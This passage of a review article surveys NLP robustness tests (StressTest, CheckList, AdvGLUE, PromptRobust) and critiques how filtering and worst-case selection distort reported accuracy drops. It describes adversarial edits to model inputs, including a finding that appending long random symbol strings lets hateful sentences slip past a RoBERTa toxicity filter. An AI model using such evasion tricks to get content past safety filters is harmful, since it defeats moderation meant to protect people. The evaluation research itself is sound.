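The result for length mismatch is weak for a different reason. Fine-tuning did not close ESIM's gap, but that gap was only 2.5% to begin with. The sentence encoders in the 2018 study lost 17.7 points on the same test. The most likely explanation is that ESIM compares the words of the two sentences directly, while a sentence encoder must first compress the whole premise, including five copies of "and true is true", into one list of numbers.

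Spelling errors are a better example of a lasting weakness. Fine-tuning on misspelled pairs did not help much, even when the researchers gave ESIM a component that reads words letter by letter.

### When practice does harm

Fine-tuning closed the whole gap on the numerical reasoning test, with 100 examples for ESIM and 750 for decomposable attention, but both models then did substantially worse on the original pairs. Fifty or a hundred examples are unlikely to teach a model arithmetic. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules, based only on whether "more than" or "less than" appears and in which sentence, label 82% of the test correctly. The models probably learned something like these rules, which do not hold for ordinary NLI pairs.

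The SQuAD distractors gave a similar result. After fine-tuning on 400 paragraphs with an added sentence, BiDAF recovered more than 60% of the F1 it had lost, but its score on ordinary SQuAD fell by 7%. QANet, another reading system, followed the same trend. The distractor always comes at the end of the paragraph, so a system can avoid it by ignoring the last sentence, and Jia and Liang had already shown that systems trained on these examples do so. Ignoring the last sentence would lower scores on ordinary paragraphs, where it sometimes contains the answer. Liu and colleagues think this shortcut is the likely cause of the drop, although they did not check by moving the distractor.

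In both cases, the altered examples contained a pattern that the testers had not intended to teach. Fixed phrases are especially prone to this problem because they alter every example in the same way.

### BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet

By 2020, transformer-based models had replaced the systems in the original study. A transformer can use every other word in the input when it processes each word, and models such as BERT learn from large amounts of general text before being trained on a specific task. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) ran StressTest on the large versions of three transformer-based models.

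| Model | Original | Word overlap | Negation | Length mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 90.0 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 87.5 |
| XLNet | 89.2 | 71.0 | 60.0 | 87.2 |
| BERT | 86.0 | 61.2 | 57.3 | 83.7 |
| **Average drop in points** | | **22.9** | **29.6** | **2.3** |

The transformers scored higher than earlier models on every test, and Aspillaga and colleagues conclude that they are more robust. But on word overlap and negation, the transformers lost more points on average than the six models from 2018. The relative drops were about the same in 2018 and 2020, roughly a quarter on word overlap and a third on negation. The 2020 paper's comparison looks more favourable to the transformers because one of its two older models is Nie and Bansal's, which had the largest drops in the original study. Length mismatch was the exception and almost stopped being a problem.

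On both hypothesis tests, BERT and XLNet mainly mistook entailment for neutral, as the older models had, while RoBERTa mainly mistook neutral for entailment. Low word overlap can't explain RoBERTa's errors, because it should push a model towards neutral. Negation can't explain them either, because RoBERTa made the same mistake when the phrase was "and true is true".

A repetition experiment provides further evidence against the overlap explanation for transformers. Aspillaga and colleagues added "and true is true" between one and five times to either the premise or the hypothesis and tested XLNet. In the premise, the phrase had almost no effect at any number of repetitions. In the hypothesis, one copy lowered accuracy by about 20 points, but further copies raised it again, almost to the original level with five. The other two models behaved similarly. Each copy in the hypothesis lowers the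 share of its words that also appear in the premise, so accuracy should have kept falling if overlap were the cause. Perhaps repetition made the phrase easier to recognise as filler, while a single copy looked like part of the claim.

Aspillaga and colleagues also tested the same three models on Jia and Liang's distractors. Adding one unselected sentence to each SQuAD paragraph lowered exact-match scores by 15.5 to 17.9 points. Adding tautologies to the hypothesis lowered the same models' scores by 18 to 31 points. The tasks and measures differ, so the comparison is rough, but in this case an empty phrase lowered scores at least as much as a sentence written to resemble the question.

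### Newer runs

Larger models narrowed the gap when fine-tuned for the task. In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters. For each test, they reported the best result among the models that scored at least 85% on ordinary data. These results were 89.5% on length mismatch, 83.1% on word overlap and 76.8% on negation. The negation score was still 14.4 points below the same model's accuracy on ordinary data. A typical model would do worse on all three tests, since each figure is the best of many.

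General-purpose chat models, which answer from instructions without fine-tuning on MultiNLI, lost more accuracy. In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) added one of six phrases at random to the hypothesis in each of 3,000 MultiNLI pairs. The phrases included "and false is not true", "and green is not red" and "and no square is a circle".

| Model | Prompt | Original | With phrase | Drop in points |
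|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Answer directly | 85.6 | 54.3 | 31.3 |
| GPT-4 | Reason step by step | 81.3 | 58.3 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4 | Reason step by step, with worked examples | 83.0 | 67.3 | 15.7 |
| Gemini-Pro | Answer directly | 76.2 | 53.1 | 23.1 |
| Gemini-Pro | Reason step by step | 72.7 | 65.2 | 7.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | Answer directly | 74.5 | 59.7 | 14.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | Reason step by step | 79.0 | 62.1 | 16.9 |

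GPT-4 lost about as much as RoBERTa had four years earlier. Written reasoning reduced the drop for GPT-4 and Gemini-Pro but not for Llama 3. GPT-4 also predicted contradiction more often after the change, the mistake the 2018 researchers had expected but not found. The negation test may therefore actually measure the effect of negation on this model.

Two of the six phrases are poor tautologies. "Nothing comes from nothing" is a philosophical claim, and "history never change" is ungrammatical and arguably false. The correct label is therefore less certain for the one-third of the pairs that received either phrase.

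The effect also depends on the task. When Yuan and colleagues added negation phrases in the same way to film-review sentences and asked whether each was positive or negative, GPT-4 fell only from 93.0% to 90.2%. "Green is not red" expresses no opinion about a film, so a model can ignore it. In an NLI hypothesis, the phrase is part of the claim the model has to judge, and the premise contains nothing about green or red, so a model that looks for explicit support there will not find any.

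Later models still seem to do worse on StressTest than on ordinary pairs, though the evidence is less direct. In *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, Honda and Oka (2025) gave several models eight solved examples and reported one combined StressTest score for each model. GPT-4o scored 78.3% on StressTest and 91.0% on SNLI, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 80.5% and 87.2%. StressTest uses MultiNLI pairs, so these gaps combine the effect of the phrases with the difference between MultiNLI and SNLI. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on StressTest (66.0%) than on SNLI (59.6%). When the solved examples included an explanation for every possible label, GPT-4o's StressTest score rose to 82.4%.

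Tautologies lower accuracy much less when they are separate from the claim. In *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025) put sentences such as "True is not false" before logic problems with yes-or-no answers. Across seven models, average accuracy stayed between 73% and 74%, whether the models answered directly or reasoned step by step. This fits the earlier finding that XLNet ignored the phrase when it was in the premise, but the prompt also made the task easier by warning that the text might contain irrelevant details and including some in two of its three solved examples.

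The same sentences did cause trouble when the models had to translate each problem into formal logic for a theorem prover to solve. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B fell from 77% to 53%. In the most common errors caused by the added text, the models tried to translate the tautology along with the rest of the problem and used symbols for "true" and "false" that the formal language did not define, so the prover could not read the result.

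## CheckList and random links in tweets

StressTest covers one task, and its designers chose the tests after studying one model's errors. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted a procedure for testing any model on any language task, including commercial models whose inner workings are secret. With CheckList, a tester works through a list of skills and tests each one in up to three ways. One test adds an invented link or username to a tweet.

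### Ideas from software testing

Software engineers usually write many small tests for a program, each for one behaviour, rather than judge it by a single overall score. They often treat the program as a black box, checking its outputs for given inputs without looking at the code. CheckList adapts two of their methods.

A unit test checks one small part of a program on inputs with known outputs. Language models don't have separate parts for separate skills, so Ribeiro and colleagues test capabilities instead, such as handling negation.

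Metamorphic testing, which T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed in 1998, compares a program's outputs for related inputs. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) gives the example of a program that squares numbers. A number and its negative have the same square, so if the program returns different results for the two, it has a fault. The tester does not need to know the square of either number.

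A CheckList tester fills in a grid. The rows are capabilities, and Ribeiro and colleagues suggest at least ten: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to typos and irrelevant changes, named entities, fairness, the order of events, negation, coreference (working out who "she" is), semantic roles (who did what to whom) and logic. The columns are three types of test:

| Type | What the tester does | Example | The model passes if |
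|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Writes simple inputs with known answers | "I didn't love the food." | It answers "negative" |
| Invariance | Makes a label-preserving change | Replaces "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet asking an airline to fly there | Its prediction stays the same |
| Directional expectation | Makes a change that should push the prediction one way | Adds "You are lame." to a tweet to an airline | The predicted sentiment does not become more positive |

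Templates let the tester write many cases at once. For the first example, the tester lists several negations, positive verbs and things an airline provides, and the software produces every combination. The software can also use RoBERTa to suggest words for a gap. For "I really ___ the flight", RoBERTa suggests "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret", and the tester sorts them by sentiment.

Part of the grid for Google's sentiment service shows why one type of test is not enough:

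| Capability | Minimum functionality | Invariance | Directional expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 15.0% | 16.2% | 34.6% |
| Named entities | 0.0% | 20.8% | – |
| Negation | 76.4% | – | – |

*Failure rates.*

Google's service passed every simple test of named entities, but swapping one place name for another changed its prediction in a fifth of cases.

### Testing without labelled data

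An invariance test only checks whether the prediction changes, so Ribeiro and colleagues could use unlabelled tweets to airlines. If an edit preserves a tweet's correct label but changes the model's prediction, at least one of the two predictions must be wrong. A failure rate of 20% therefore means that the model misclassified at least 20% of the tweets before or after the edit, although the test does not show which prediction was wrong.

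Passing is much less informative about accuracy. A model that labels every tweet positive passes every invariance test. It also passes the directional test in the table, because its prediction never becomes more positive. Only a minimum functionality test would expose it. BERT is a less extreme case. Replacing neutral words with other neutral words changed only 10.2% of its predictions, but BERT misclassified 94.6% of short neutral sentences such as "The company is Australian." Its training data contained only positive and negative labels.

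Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, measured how often wrong answers slip through. They ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and an open model called Hermes 2. The tests used 36 rules about how outputs should compare, most of which required the answer to stay the same. The researchers chose datasets with known answers so that they could also check the answer to each original input:

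| | Passed the test | Failed the test |
|---|---|---|
| **Original answer right** | 53% | 11% |
| **Original answer wrong** | 27% | 10% |

The models' original answer was wrong in about 37% of cases, and they still passed the test in nearly three-quarters of those. The tests also caught errors that ordinary labels would miss. In 11% of cases, the original answer was right but the models failed the test, probably because they got the altered input wrong.

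A failed test does not always mean the model is at fault. Cho and colleagues examined more than 900 failures by hand and judged 62% of them to be real. The most common cause of false alarms was a bad alteration, such as misspelling "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about Chile.

For one of the 36 rules, the researchers ran the same input twice without changing it, and the test failed 10% of the time. Adding a random sentence to the end of the input produced a failure rate of 11% on a slightly different mix of tasks. Some of these failures may come from the software that compared the answers, which could treat two wordings of one answer as different. Even so, the added sentence may have had almost no effect beyond the models' ordinary variation. This is a strong reason to run the original inputs twice when testing a chat model. Repeating them matters much less for a classifier such as BERT,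 which normally gives the same prediction for the same input.

### The link test

The random-string test is an invariance test in the robustness row. It adds an invented shortened link or user name to a tweet. For example, it adds "@pi9QDK" to the end of a tweet to JetBlue about a selfie. A model fails if its prediction changes and the probability moves by more than 0.1. The second condition excludes borderline tweets that change category because of a tiny change in probability.

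Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial services in November 2019, along with BERT and RoBERTa models fine-tuned on sentences from film reviews:

| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random links and user names | Invariance | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Typos (two neighbouring letters swapped) | Invariance | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
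| Different place names | Invariance | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Negation at the end of the sentence | Minimum functionality | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |

*Failure rates in %.*

Adding links and user names changed more predictions than adding typos did for all five models, including about a quarter of Amazon's. Four of the models had far higher failure rates on negation at the end of a sentence, as in "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the negation test counts wrong answers on sentences written for the test, while the link test counts changed answers on real tweets.

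Ribeiro and colleagues did not use the models to choose the strings, which they describe as "random (not adversarial)". But they chose which tests to publish, and their table shows a subset with high failure rates, so the link test may be harder than a typical CheckList test.

The test was also realistic in its original setting, since a real shortened link in a tweet looks as random as an invented one. All three companies listed social media as a use for their services, so their customers could have run into the same problem. Later benchmarks used random strings in other tasks, and in most of those they are much less natural.

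The label is also unlikely to change. Programs that search for damaging word or letter edits are more likely to change it. Gupta and colleagues used GPT-4 to check the output of five such programs on NLI pairs. Edits from three of the programs had changed the correct label in about 40% of cases on average, though the researchers estimate that GPT-4 was wrong 10% to 20% of the time.

Ribeiro and colleagues do not explain why links had such an effect. A lack of training on tweets does not fully explain it, because RoBERTa had the lowest failure rate of the five models even though its sentiment training came from film reviews. RoBERTa may have failed less often because it rarely predicted "neutral", so a small change in its output was less likely to move a tweet into a different category.

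A related test, which adds an irrelevant sentence to a SQuAD paragraph, changed 9.8% of a large BERT model's answers. Aspillaga and colleagues had found drops of 15.5 to 17.9 points for BERT and similar models on AddOneSent, where the added sentence resembles the question. The share of answers that change is usually at least as large as the drop in accuracy, so resemblance to the question probably made the added sentence more harmful.

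### Two user studies

Ribeiro and colleagues also studied whether CheckList helps people find faults. They first invited the team behind Microsoft's sentiment service to a session of about five hours. The team already tested the service on public benchmarks and on its own collections of difficult cases, including negation. The researchers explained the method without showing the tests they had written, and helped with the programming. The team thought of about 30 tests and had time to run about 20. Some were new to the researchers, including tests of the hashtag "#IHateYou" and the implied complaint in "I wish it was good".

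The team found many previously unknown bugs and said it would adopt the method. This is encouraging, since the service had already been through many rounds of fixes. But there was no comparison group, and five hours of concentrated testing with expert help might have turned up new bugs under any method.

The second study did have a comparison group. Eighteen people with at least moderate experience with language software, eight from industry and ten from universities, spent two hours testing a BERT model that predicts whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. Six received no guidance, six received the list of capabilities, and six received both the list and the template software.

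| Average per person | No guidance | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Cases per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198.0 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

Most of the increase in bugs found came from the list. The templates multiplied the number of cases by about 40 but added less than one bug per person, a difference too small to rely on with six people in each group. Participants rated the seriousness of their own bugs, but another person who had written no tests gave nearly identical ratings overall.

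Because time was short, the participants wrote only minimum functionality tests. The study therefore supports listing skills before testing a model, but provides no evidence about invariance tests such as the one with links.

### CheckList on later models

Models with similar failure rates can fail on different cases. In *How Emotionally Stable is ALBERT?*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2021) trained ALBERT, a relative of BERT, ten times on the same film-review data, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the training examples. After excluding one unusually weak run, they found that the other nine scored between 94.2% and 95.1% on ordinary data and had similar failure rates on most CheckList tests, but often failed on different cases. A bug found in one model may therefore be absent from another trained with a different seed, which may have different bugs.

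In 2023, Gupta and colleagues asked which of the field's robustness tests were still difficult. They collected 101 combinations of training and test data from recent papers and fine-tuned their 19 models on them. In 14 combinations where the test data came from a different source, at least one model scored above 90% on ordinary data and lost no more than 3 points on the new data. The results on challenge sets, which researchers build to be difficult, depended on the task:

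| Task | Challenge set | Best score | Gap to ordinary data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Film reviews with small edits that reverse the sentiment | 95.7 | 0.3 |
| Reading comprehension | AddOneSent | 85.0 | 8.8 |
| Duplicate questions | PAWS-QQP, pairs with similar words in a different order | 50.9 | 42.2 |
| NLI | ANLI (third round), pairs written to fool models | 49.6 | 42.5 |

Sentiment models had largely overcome their challenge sets, while models for the other three tasks still failed many of theirs.

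CheckList also remained difficult for models that detect duplicate questions. All 19 models scored above 89% on ordinary data but much lower on 53 CheckList tests, where the weakest had an accuracy of only 51%. The best models exceeded 95% on 24 of the 53 tests. Increasing model size helped, but not reliably. The largest T5 model, with 11 billion parameters, scored below 60% on 8 tests, while the largest GPT-2 did so on 19. In the OPT family, moving to a larger model lowered accuracy by 10 points or more on 20 tests.

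Most of these tests do not involve distractors, but one that does was hard for every model. It uses pairs such as "My pet cat eats soy. Is it normal for animals to eat soy?" and the same text with "monkey" in place of "cat". Models should label the questions as duplicates, because the remark about the pet does not affect the question. No model got more than 60% of these pairs right.

In a companion test, the opening sentence changes what the question means. "Is this a common injury?" means something different after a sentence about a hurt hip than after one about a hurt thigh. To pass both tests, a model has to work out whether the question depends on the sentence before it. The label in the soy example is slightly debatable, since someone who mentions a cat may be asking about cats.

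### SynthEval and added text that changes the answer

Writing good CheckList tests takes time and experience. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *SYNTHEVAL*, used a language model to do part of the work:

1. Llama 2 7B writes 100,000 sentences, each starting from a few words taken from an existing dataset.
2. Llama 2 and a smaller model trained for the task both classify the sentences. The software keeps the 10,000 on which their predictions differ most.
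3. People look for patterns in those sentences, turn them into templates with known answers, and test the smaller model on the results.

One pattern was a statement followed by a retraction, as in "I thought this book was awful. I was wrong." A RoBERTa model trained on 15 sentiment datasets scored 92.4% on ordinary film-review sentences but 10.2% on this pattern.

Adding the short sentence "I was wrong" sharply lowers accuracy, but it also reverses the meaning, so the correct answer changes from negative to positive. A model fails this test if it ignores the added sentence, unlike the link test, where the error is reacting to the added text. The 82-point gap is therefore not evidence that irrelevant text lowers the model's accuracy. It is also not typical of the model's performance on simple sentences, since the researchers looked for patterns among cases where its predictions differed from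 Llama 2's.

Zhao and colleagues included one test with random strings. Llama 2 sometimes ended its sentences with meaningless symbols, so they added such symbols to hateful sentences and tested whether a model still recognised the sentences as toxic. A RoBERTa model that had caught every example of a very similar sentence caught only 5.9% with 60 to 70 symbols at the end, and 1.9% with the symbols at the beginning. With ten symbols, it again caught every example.

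Zhao and colleagues suggest that the long strings drowned out the short sentences. Ordinary posts rarely contain 60 random symbols, but someone trying to get past a filter could easily add them.

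## The same strings reused in AdvGLUE and PromptRobust

StressTest has six tests, and CheckList can cover as many skills as a tester chooses, but several later benchmarks use "StressTest" to mean only a tautology at the end of some text and "CheckList" to mean only a random string. Much of this narrowing comes from AdvGLUE and PromptRobust. Both treated the strings as attacks, meaning changes intended to make a model fail, and compared them with attacks that replace words. The strings did more damage than any other automatic change in AdvGLUE, but less than any other change in PromptRobust. Part of that disagreement probably comes from how each benchmark chose what to keep.

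### How AdvGLUE divided the two suites

GLUE is a standard collection of language tests. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, applied 14 attack methods to five of its tasks: film-review sentiment, duplicate questions, MultiNLI, a smaller NLI dataset called RTE, and QNLI, in which a model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. They split StressTest and CheckList between two categories:

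| Material | Category in AdvGLUE | Test items |
|---|---|---|
| StressTest's three tautologies; CheckList's random links and user names | Distraction | 1,013 |
| CheckList's templates on negation and the order of events | Human-crafted | 303 |
| StressTest's numerical reasoning pairs | Human-crafted | 194 |

Distraction is the largest of AdvGLUE's eleven categories and makes up a fifth of its 4,978 test items. AdvGLUE does not use StressTest's antonym and spelling tests.

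AdvGLUE also moved the five copies of "and true is true" from the premise, where Naik and colleagues had put them, to the end of the hypothesis. In that position, five copies did far less damage to XLNet than one, so the longest tautology may be the mildest of the three for models of this kind. AdvGLUE adds the random links to film-review sentences and QNLI questions instead of tweets. In one example, an invented link follows a question about the population of the Dutch Republic. Wang and colleagues left the duplicate-question task out of this category because added text might change whether two questions mean the same thing.

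The human-crafted category includes Jia and Liang's distracting sentences, but without the paragraphs containing the real answers, so there is no correct answer for them to distract from. For example, a model receives the question "What day was the Super Bowl played on?" and the sentence "The Champ Bowl was played on August 18th, 1991", and has to classify the sentence as not answering the question.

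### What the filtering removed

Most of AdvGLUE's automatic methods search for a damaging change by querying a surrogate, a model that stands in for those the benchmark will later test. Wang and colleagues used three surrogates: BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. They then filtered the results in several steps. For the five word-level methods, the average shares across the five tasks were:

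| Requirement | Share of all candidates removed |
|---|---|
| The item fools all three surrogates | 55% |
| The change affects no more than 15% of the words | 26% |
| At least four of five annotators agree on the label | 8% |
| The agreed label matches the original | 5% |

Only about 7% remained after filtering. The paper's abstract says that around 90% of the generated examples change the original meaning or mislead people, but this breakdown does not support such a strong claim. More than half failed because they did not fool every surrogate, which is no evidence that their labels were wrong. Of the roughly 19% that reached the annotators, about 63% failed, which is still high enough to be a good reason not to trust automatic word substitutions without checking them.

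Wang and colleagues did not have people check the links and tautologies because they considered them valid "by definition". That assumption is mostly reasonable, since Naik and colleagues' annotators agreed with the original labels about as often as people do on unaltered pairs. But if a benchmark keeps only the items that models get wrong, pairs with doubtful labels will make up a larger share of it.

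### Very low scores on the distraction items

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned new copies of several models and tested them on the finished benchmark:

| Model | Ordinary GLUE | Word-level attacks | Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 39.8 | 24.2 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 46.0 | 33.3 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 56.0 | 41.9 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 62.2 | 42.2 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 67.2 | 47.2 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 67.5 | 49.1 |

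*Average score in %. The word-level column is the mean of five attack methods, and the distraction column covers four of the five tasks.*

Every model scored lower on the distraction items than on any of the five word-level attacks. Wang and colleagues also tested four versions of BERT and RoBERTa trained with methods meant to increase robustness. Each did worse on the distraction items than the ordinary model it was based on.

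BERT's 24% is suspiciously low. Three of the four tasks have two possible answers and MultiNLI has three, so guessing would average about 46%. Aspillaga and colleagues added the same tautologies to every pair in a MultiNLI test set, and BERT still scored between 57% and 84%. In Ribeiro and colleagues' link test, only 11% of a BERT model's sentiment predictions changed. Results like these cannot average 24%, even allowing for differences in the data and where the phrases were placed.

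The most likely explanation is that AdvGLUE kept distraction items only if they had already fooled the surrogates. The paper never states this rule, and its descriptions of the procedure support different conclusions. The text treats the surrogate check as part of data curation, which it says distraction items did not need. The diagram shows the surrogate check as a separate step, so the strings could have gone through it and skipped only the later checks. The appendix says that all the examples it shows changed the predictions of all three surrogates. Those examples include one tautology and one random link, but two examples do not establish a rule for the other thousand or so items.

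The human-crafted items show the same pattern. BERT scored 16% on the CheckList templates, where every task has two possible answers and guessing would score about 50%, so those items were probably selected as well.

The AdvGLUE team released the annotated test set in January 2024, so a direct check would be fairly easy. A researcher could add the same strings to every item in GLUE's development set, test a newly trained BERT on the altered items, and compare its score with its score on AdvGLUE's distraction items.

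### How selection makes a weak string look strong

Suppose a surrogate and a new model both answer the same 1,000 questions correctly. A tester tries two changes on every question. Adding a random link makes each model fail on 50 questions, 30 of which both models fail. Substituting a word makes each model fail on 400, 200 of which both fail. The tester then keeps only the altered questions that the surrogate got wrong.

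| | Random link | Word substitution |
|---|---|---|
| New model's accuracy on all 1,000 altered questions | 95% | 60% |
| Questions kept because the surrogate failed | 50 | 400 |
| Kept questions that the new model also gets wrong | 30 | 200 |
| New model's accuracy on the kept questions | 40% | 50% |

The link lowered accuracy by 5 points on the full set, but it appears to lower it by 60 points on the kept questions. It also looks more harmful than the word substitution, which was actually eight times as damaging. Accuracy on the kept questions depends only on how much the two models' failures overlap, not on how often the change causes failures.

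In a real and more extreme case from AdvGLUE, a set of sentence-rewriting rules, AdvFever, fooled the surrogates on only 0.57% of the film-review sentences they had answered correctly. T3, a search-based method, fooled them on 97.7%. AdvGLUE put the few AdvFever sentences that survived filtering in the same category as T3's, so the category's score cannot show that AdvFever almost never fooled the surrogates.

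Wang and colleagues published this success rate for eight methods but not for the links or tautologies, so readers can't tell from AdvGLUE how often those strings cause an error. They also drew a similar number of items from each method, which gives rare failures as much weight as common ones.

The AdvGLUE paper responds to the objection that filtering with particular models makes a benchmark unfair by pointing out that ELECTRA, which was not a surrogate, did worse overall than RoBERTa, which was. This is good evidence that the selected items expose weaknesses shared by different models. However, the scores do not estimate how those models would do if someone added a link to an ordinary sentence.

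### PromptRobust puts the strings in the instruction

A general-purpose model needs both a test item and an instruction, such as a request to classify the following sentence as positive or negative. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) altered only the instruction in their benchmark, *PromptBench*, which they later renamed PromptRobust.

PromptRobust's StressTest attack adds one of AdvGLUE's three tautologies to the end of the instruction. Its CheckList attack adds a string of ten random letters and digits, such as "KjPJJ2a7RB", which no longer resembles a link or a user name. PromptRobust uses the same altered instruction for every item in the dataset, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues drew new strings for different tweets.

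The tautologies lost their logical role when they were reused. In one example, "and false is not true" comes after the unfinished phrase "the following problem related to", so it is not joined to any claim whose truth it could leave unchanged. The correct answer stays the same because the test item has not changed and the task is still clear.

Zhu and colleagues report relative drops as fractions, averaged over 13 datasets and four types of instruction:

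| Model | StressTest | CheckList | TextFooler | BertAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Vicuna | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| UL2 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| ChatGPT | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| **Average** | **0.11** | **0.12** | **0.31** | **0.33** |

*Average relative drop. TextFooler and BertAttack replace words. The overall averages are not simple means of the rows, because some models were tested on fewer datasets.*

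The two strings had the smallest average effects of the seven attacks in the benchmark. Individual results varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.23 for both strings and 0.33 to 0.34 for the word substitutions. The tautologies lowered scores by 2% on SQuAD but by 25% on MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing.

The average for random sequences depends heavily on Vicuna and Llama 2. For the other four models, the mean relative drop is only about 3%. An earlier version of the paper included two versions of Vicuna and no GPT-4, and its averages were 0.13 for StressTest and 0.16 for CheckList.

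Vicuna's large relative drops also start from very low scores. With unaltered instructions, it averaged 12.9% on MultiNLI, far below the 33% expected from guessing, probably because it often failed to give one of the requested labels. A relative drop of 0.64 from 12.9% would be about 8 percentage points.

The comparison with word substitution has a weakness too, because substitution can change what an instruction asks for. TextFooler turned one instruction into a request to "calculate the address" instead of the answer, so a model that followed it would get the problem wrong. Five volunteers judged at least 85% of the altered instructions acceptable, but they did not check the two strings, because these leave the original words unchanged. After Zhu and colleagues removed the instructions the volunteers had rejected, the word-substitution attacks still caused average drops of 0.29 and 0.31.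 Unclear instructions therefore account for only a small part of the difference.

### The worst of 50 random sequences

For each CheckList attack, Zhu and colleagues generated 50 random sequences. They do not say directly whether the reported drop is the average for all 50 or the result for the most harmful one. Several details suggest that it is the most harmful:

- They define an attack as a search for the change that increases the model's error most across the dataset.
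- Their count of test cases includes one altered instruction per attack for each original instruction, not 50.
- The documentation page PromptBench's *Prompt Attack* shows the StressTest attack trying all three tautologies and returning a single instruction and score. In that run all three left accuracy at 100%, so the output does not reveal how the software chooses between different scores.
- OpenCompass' *Prompt Attack*, the guide to a later evaluation suite that adopted the method, describes running the dataset repeatedly "to search the best attack".

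If so, 0.12 overstates the effect of a typical random sequence, and 0.11 overstates the effect of a typical tautology, but by less because there were only three tautologies to choose from.

A rough calculation shows how large the effect of choosing could be. Suppose random sequences do no harm on average, but each one makes 5% of the answers flip, with gains and losses equally likely. On 200 questions, the sample size for ChatGPT on most tasks, the net change would have a standard deviation of

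√(0.05/200) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 points.

The worst of 50 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.25 standard deviations below the mean, which here is 3.6 points. For a model that starts at 80%, that is a relative drop of 4.4%, more than half of the 7% reported for ChatGPT, even though the strings have no effect on average. The 5% is only an illustration, and the effect of choosing the worst sequence would be smaller if different sequences tended to flip the same borderline answers. Testers could avoid the problem by choosing the sequence on one half of the questions and measuring the drop on the other half.

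PromptRobust's transfer experiment supports the same conclusion. Zhu and colleagues took the most damaging instructions found with one model and gave them to another. In the nine pairings of T5-large, UL2, ChatGPT and Vicuna where Vicuna was not the target, random sequences changed scores by no more than 1% on average. The sequences mainly harmed the model used to choose them, as Jia and Liang had found with AddAny's gibberish. Tautologies transferred slightly better, with drops of up to 9%.

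GPT-4's result also measures transfer, because the altered instructions it received came from the search against ChatGPT. Its score of −0.02, a slight improvement, does not show how it would handle sequences chosen to lower its own performance.

In a separate experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave GPT-4 AdvGLUE items with altered instructions. Its average accuracy was 66.9% with ordinary instructions, 64.6% with a random sequence and 60.5% with a tautology. On film-review sentiment, the random sequence raised accuracy from 63.5% to 69.6%, which is nine more correct answers out of 148.

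Zhu and colleagues estimated how strongly each word in an input affected the model's output, to explain why the strings sometimes hurt and sometimes help. In one failure, a random sequence seemed to reduce the weight of the word "good" in a review. In one success, "and true is true" seemed to add weight to the correct label. This explanation fits both outcomes after the fact, but it cannot predict which strings will do harm.

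### Different benchmarks, different rankings

AdvGLUE and PromptRobust differ in too many ways to attribute differences in their results to one cause. AdvGLUE puts a tautology inside the claim that the model has to judge, while PromptRobust puts it in the instruction. They also test mostly different models, although a version of T5-large appears in both. T5-large scored 42% on AdvGLUE's distraction items, and in PromptRobust it lost 18% of its score to the tautologies and only 4% to the random sequences.

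Both benchmarks selected for strings that cause errors. AdvGLUE apparently kept individual items that fooled its surrogate models, which can turn a rare failure into a very low score. PromptRobust apparently kept one string for a whole dataset, including the items it didn't affect, so choosing the worst string inflates the drop much less. PromptRobust's figures are therefore the better guide to how much these strings lower a model's overall score, at least when the strings are in the instruction.

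### Where the narrower meanings spread

AdvGLUE still used the names StressTest and CheckList for both the human-crafted items and the strings, but PromptRobust used them only for the strings. PromptRobust's StressTest result of 0.03 for GPT-4 therefore doesn't measure how the model handles antonyms or numerical reasoning, which the original StressTest included.

Some later software adopted PromptRobust's usage. The name PromptBench now refers to a general evaluation library, which Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) describe in a separate paper, *PromptBench*. The library lists CheckList and StressTest as its two sentence-level attacks. OpenCompass also offers "checklist" and "stresstest" as options for altering an instruction.

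Other suites reuse AdvGLUE's items. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025), a platform that had tested more than 50 models by April 2025, includes 576 of them. The paper describes them as jailbreak prompts, which usually means attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. The label is misleading for items such as a film review followed by a link or an NLI pair ending in "and true is true".

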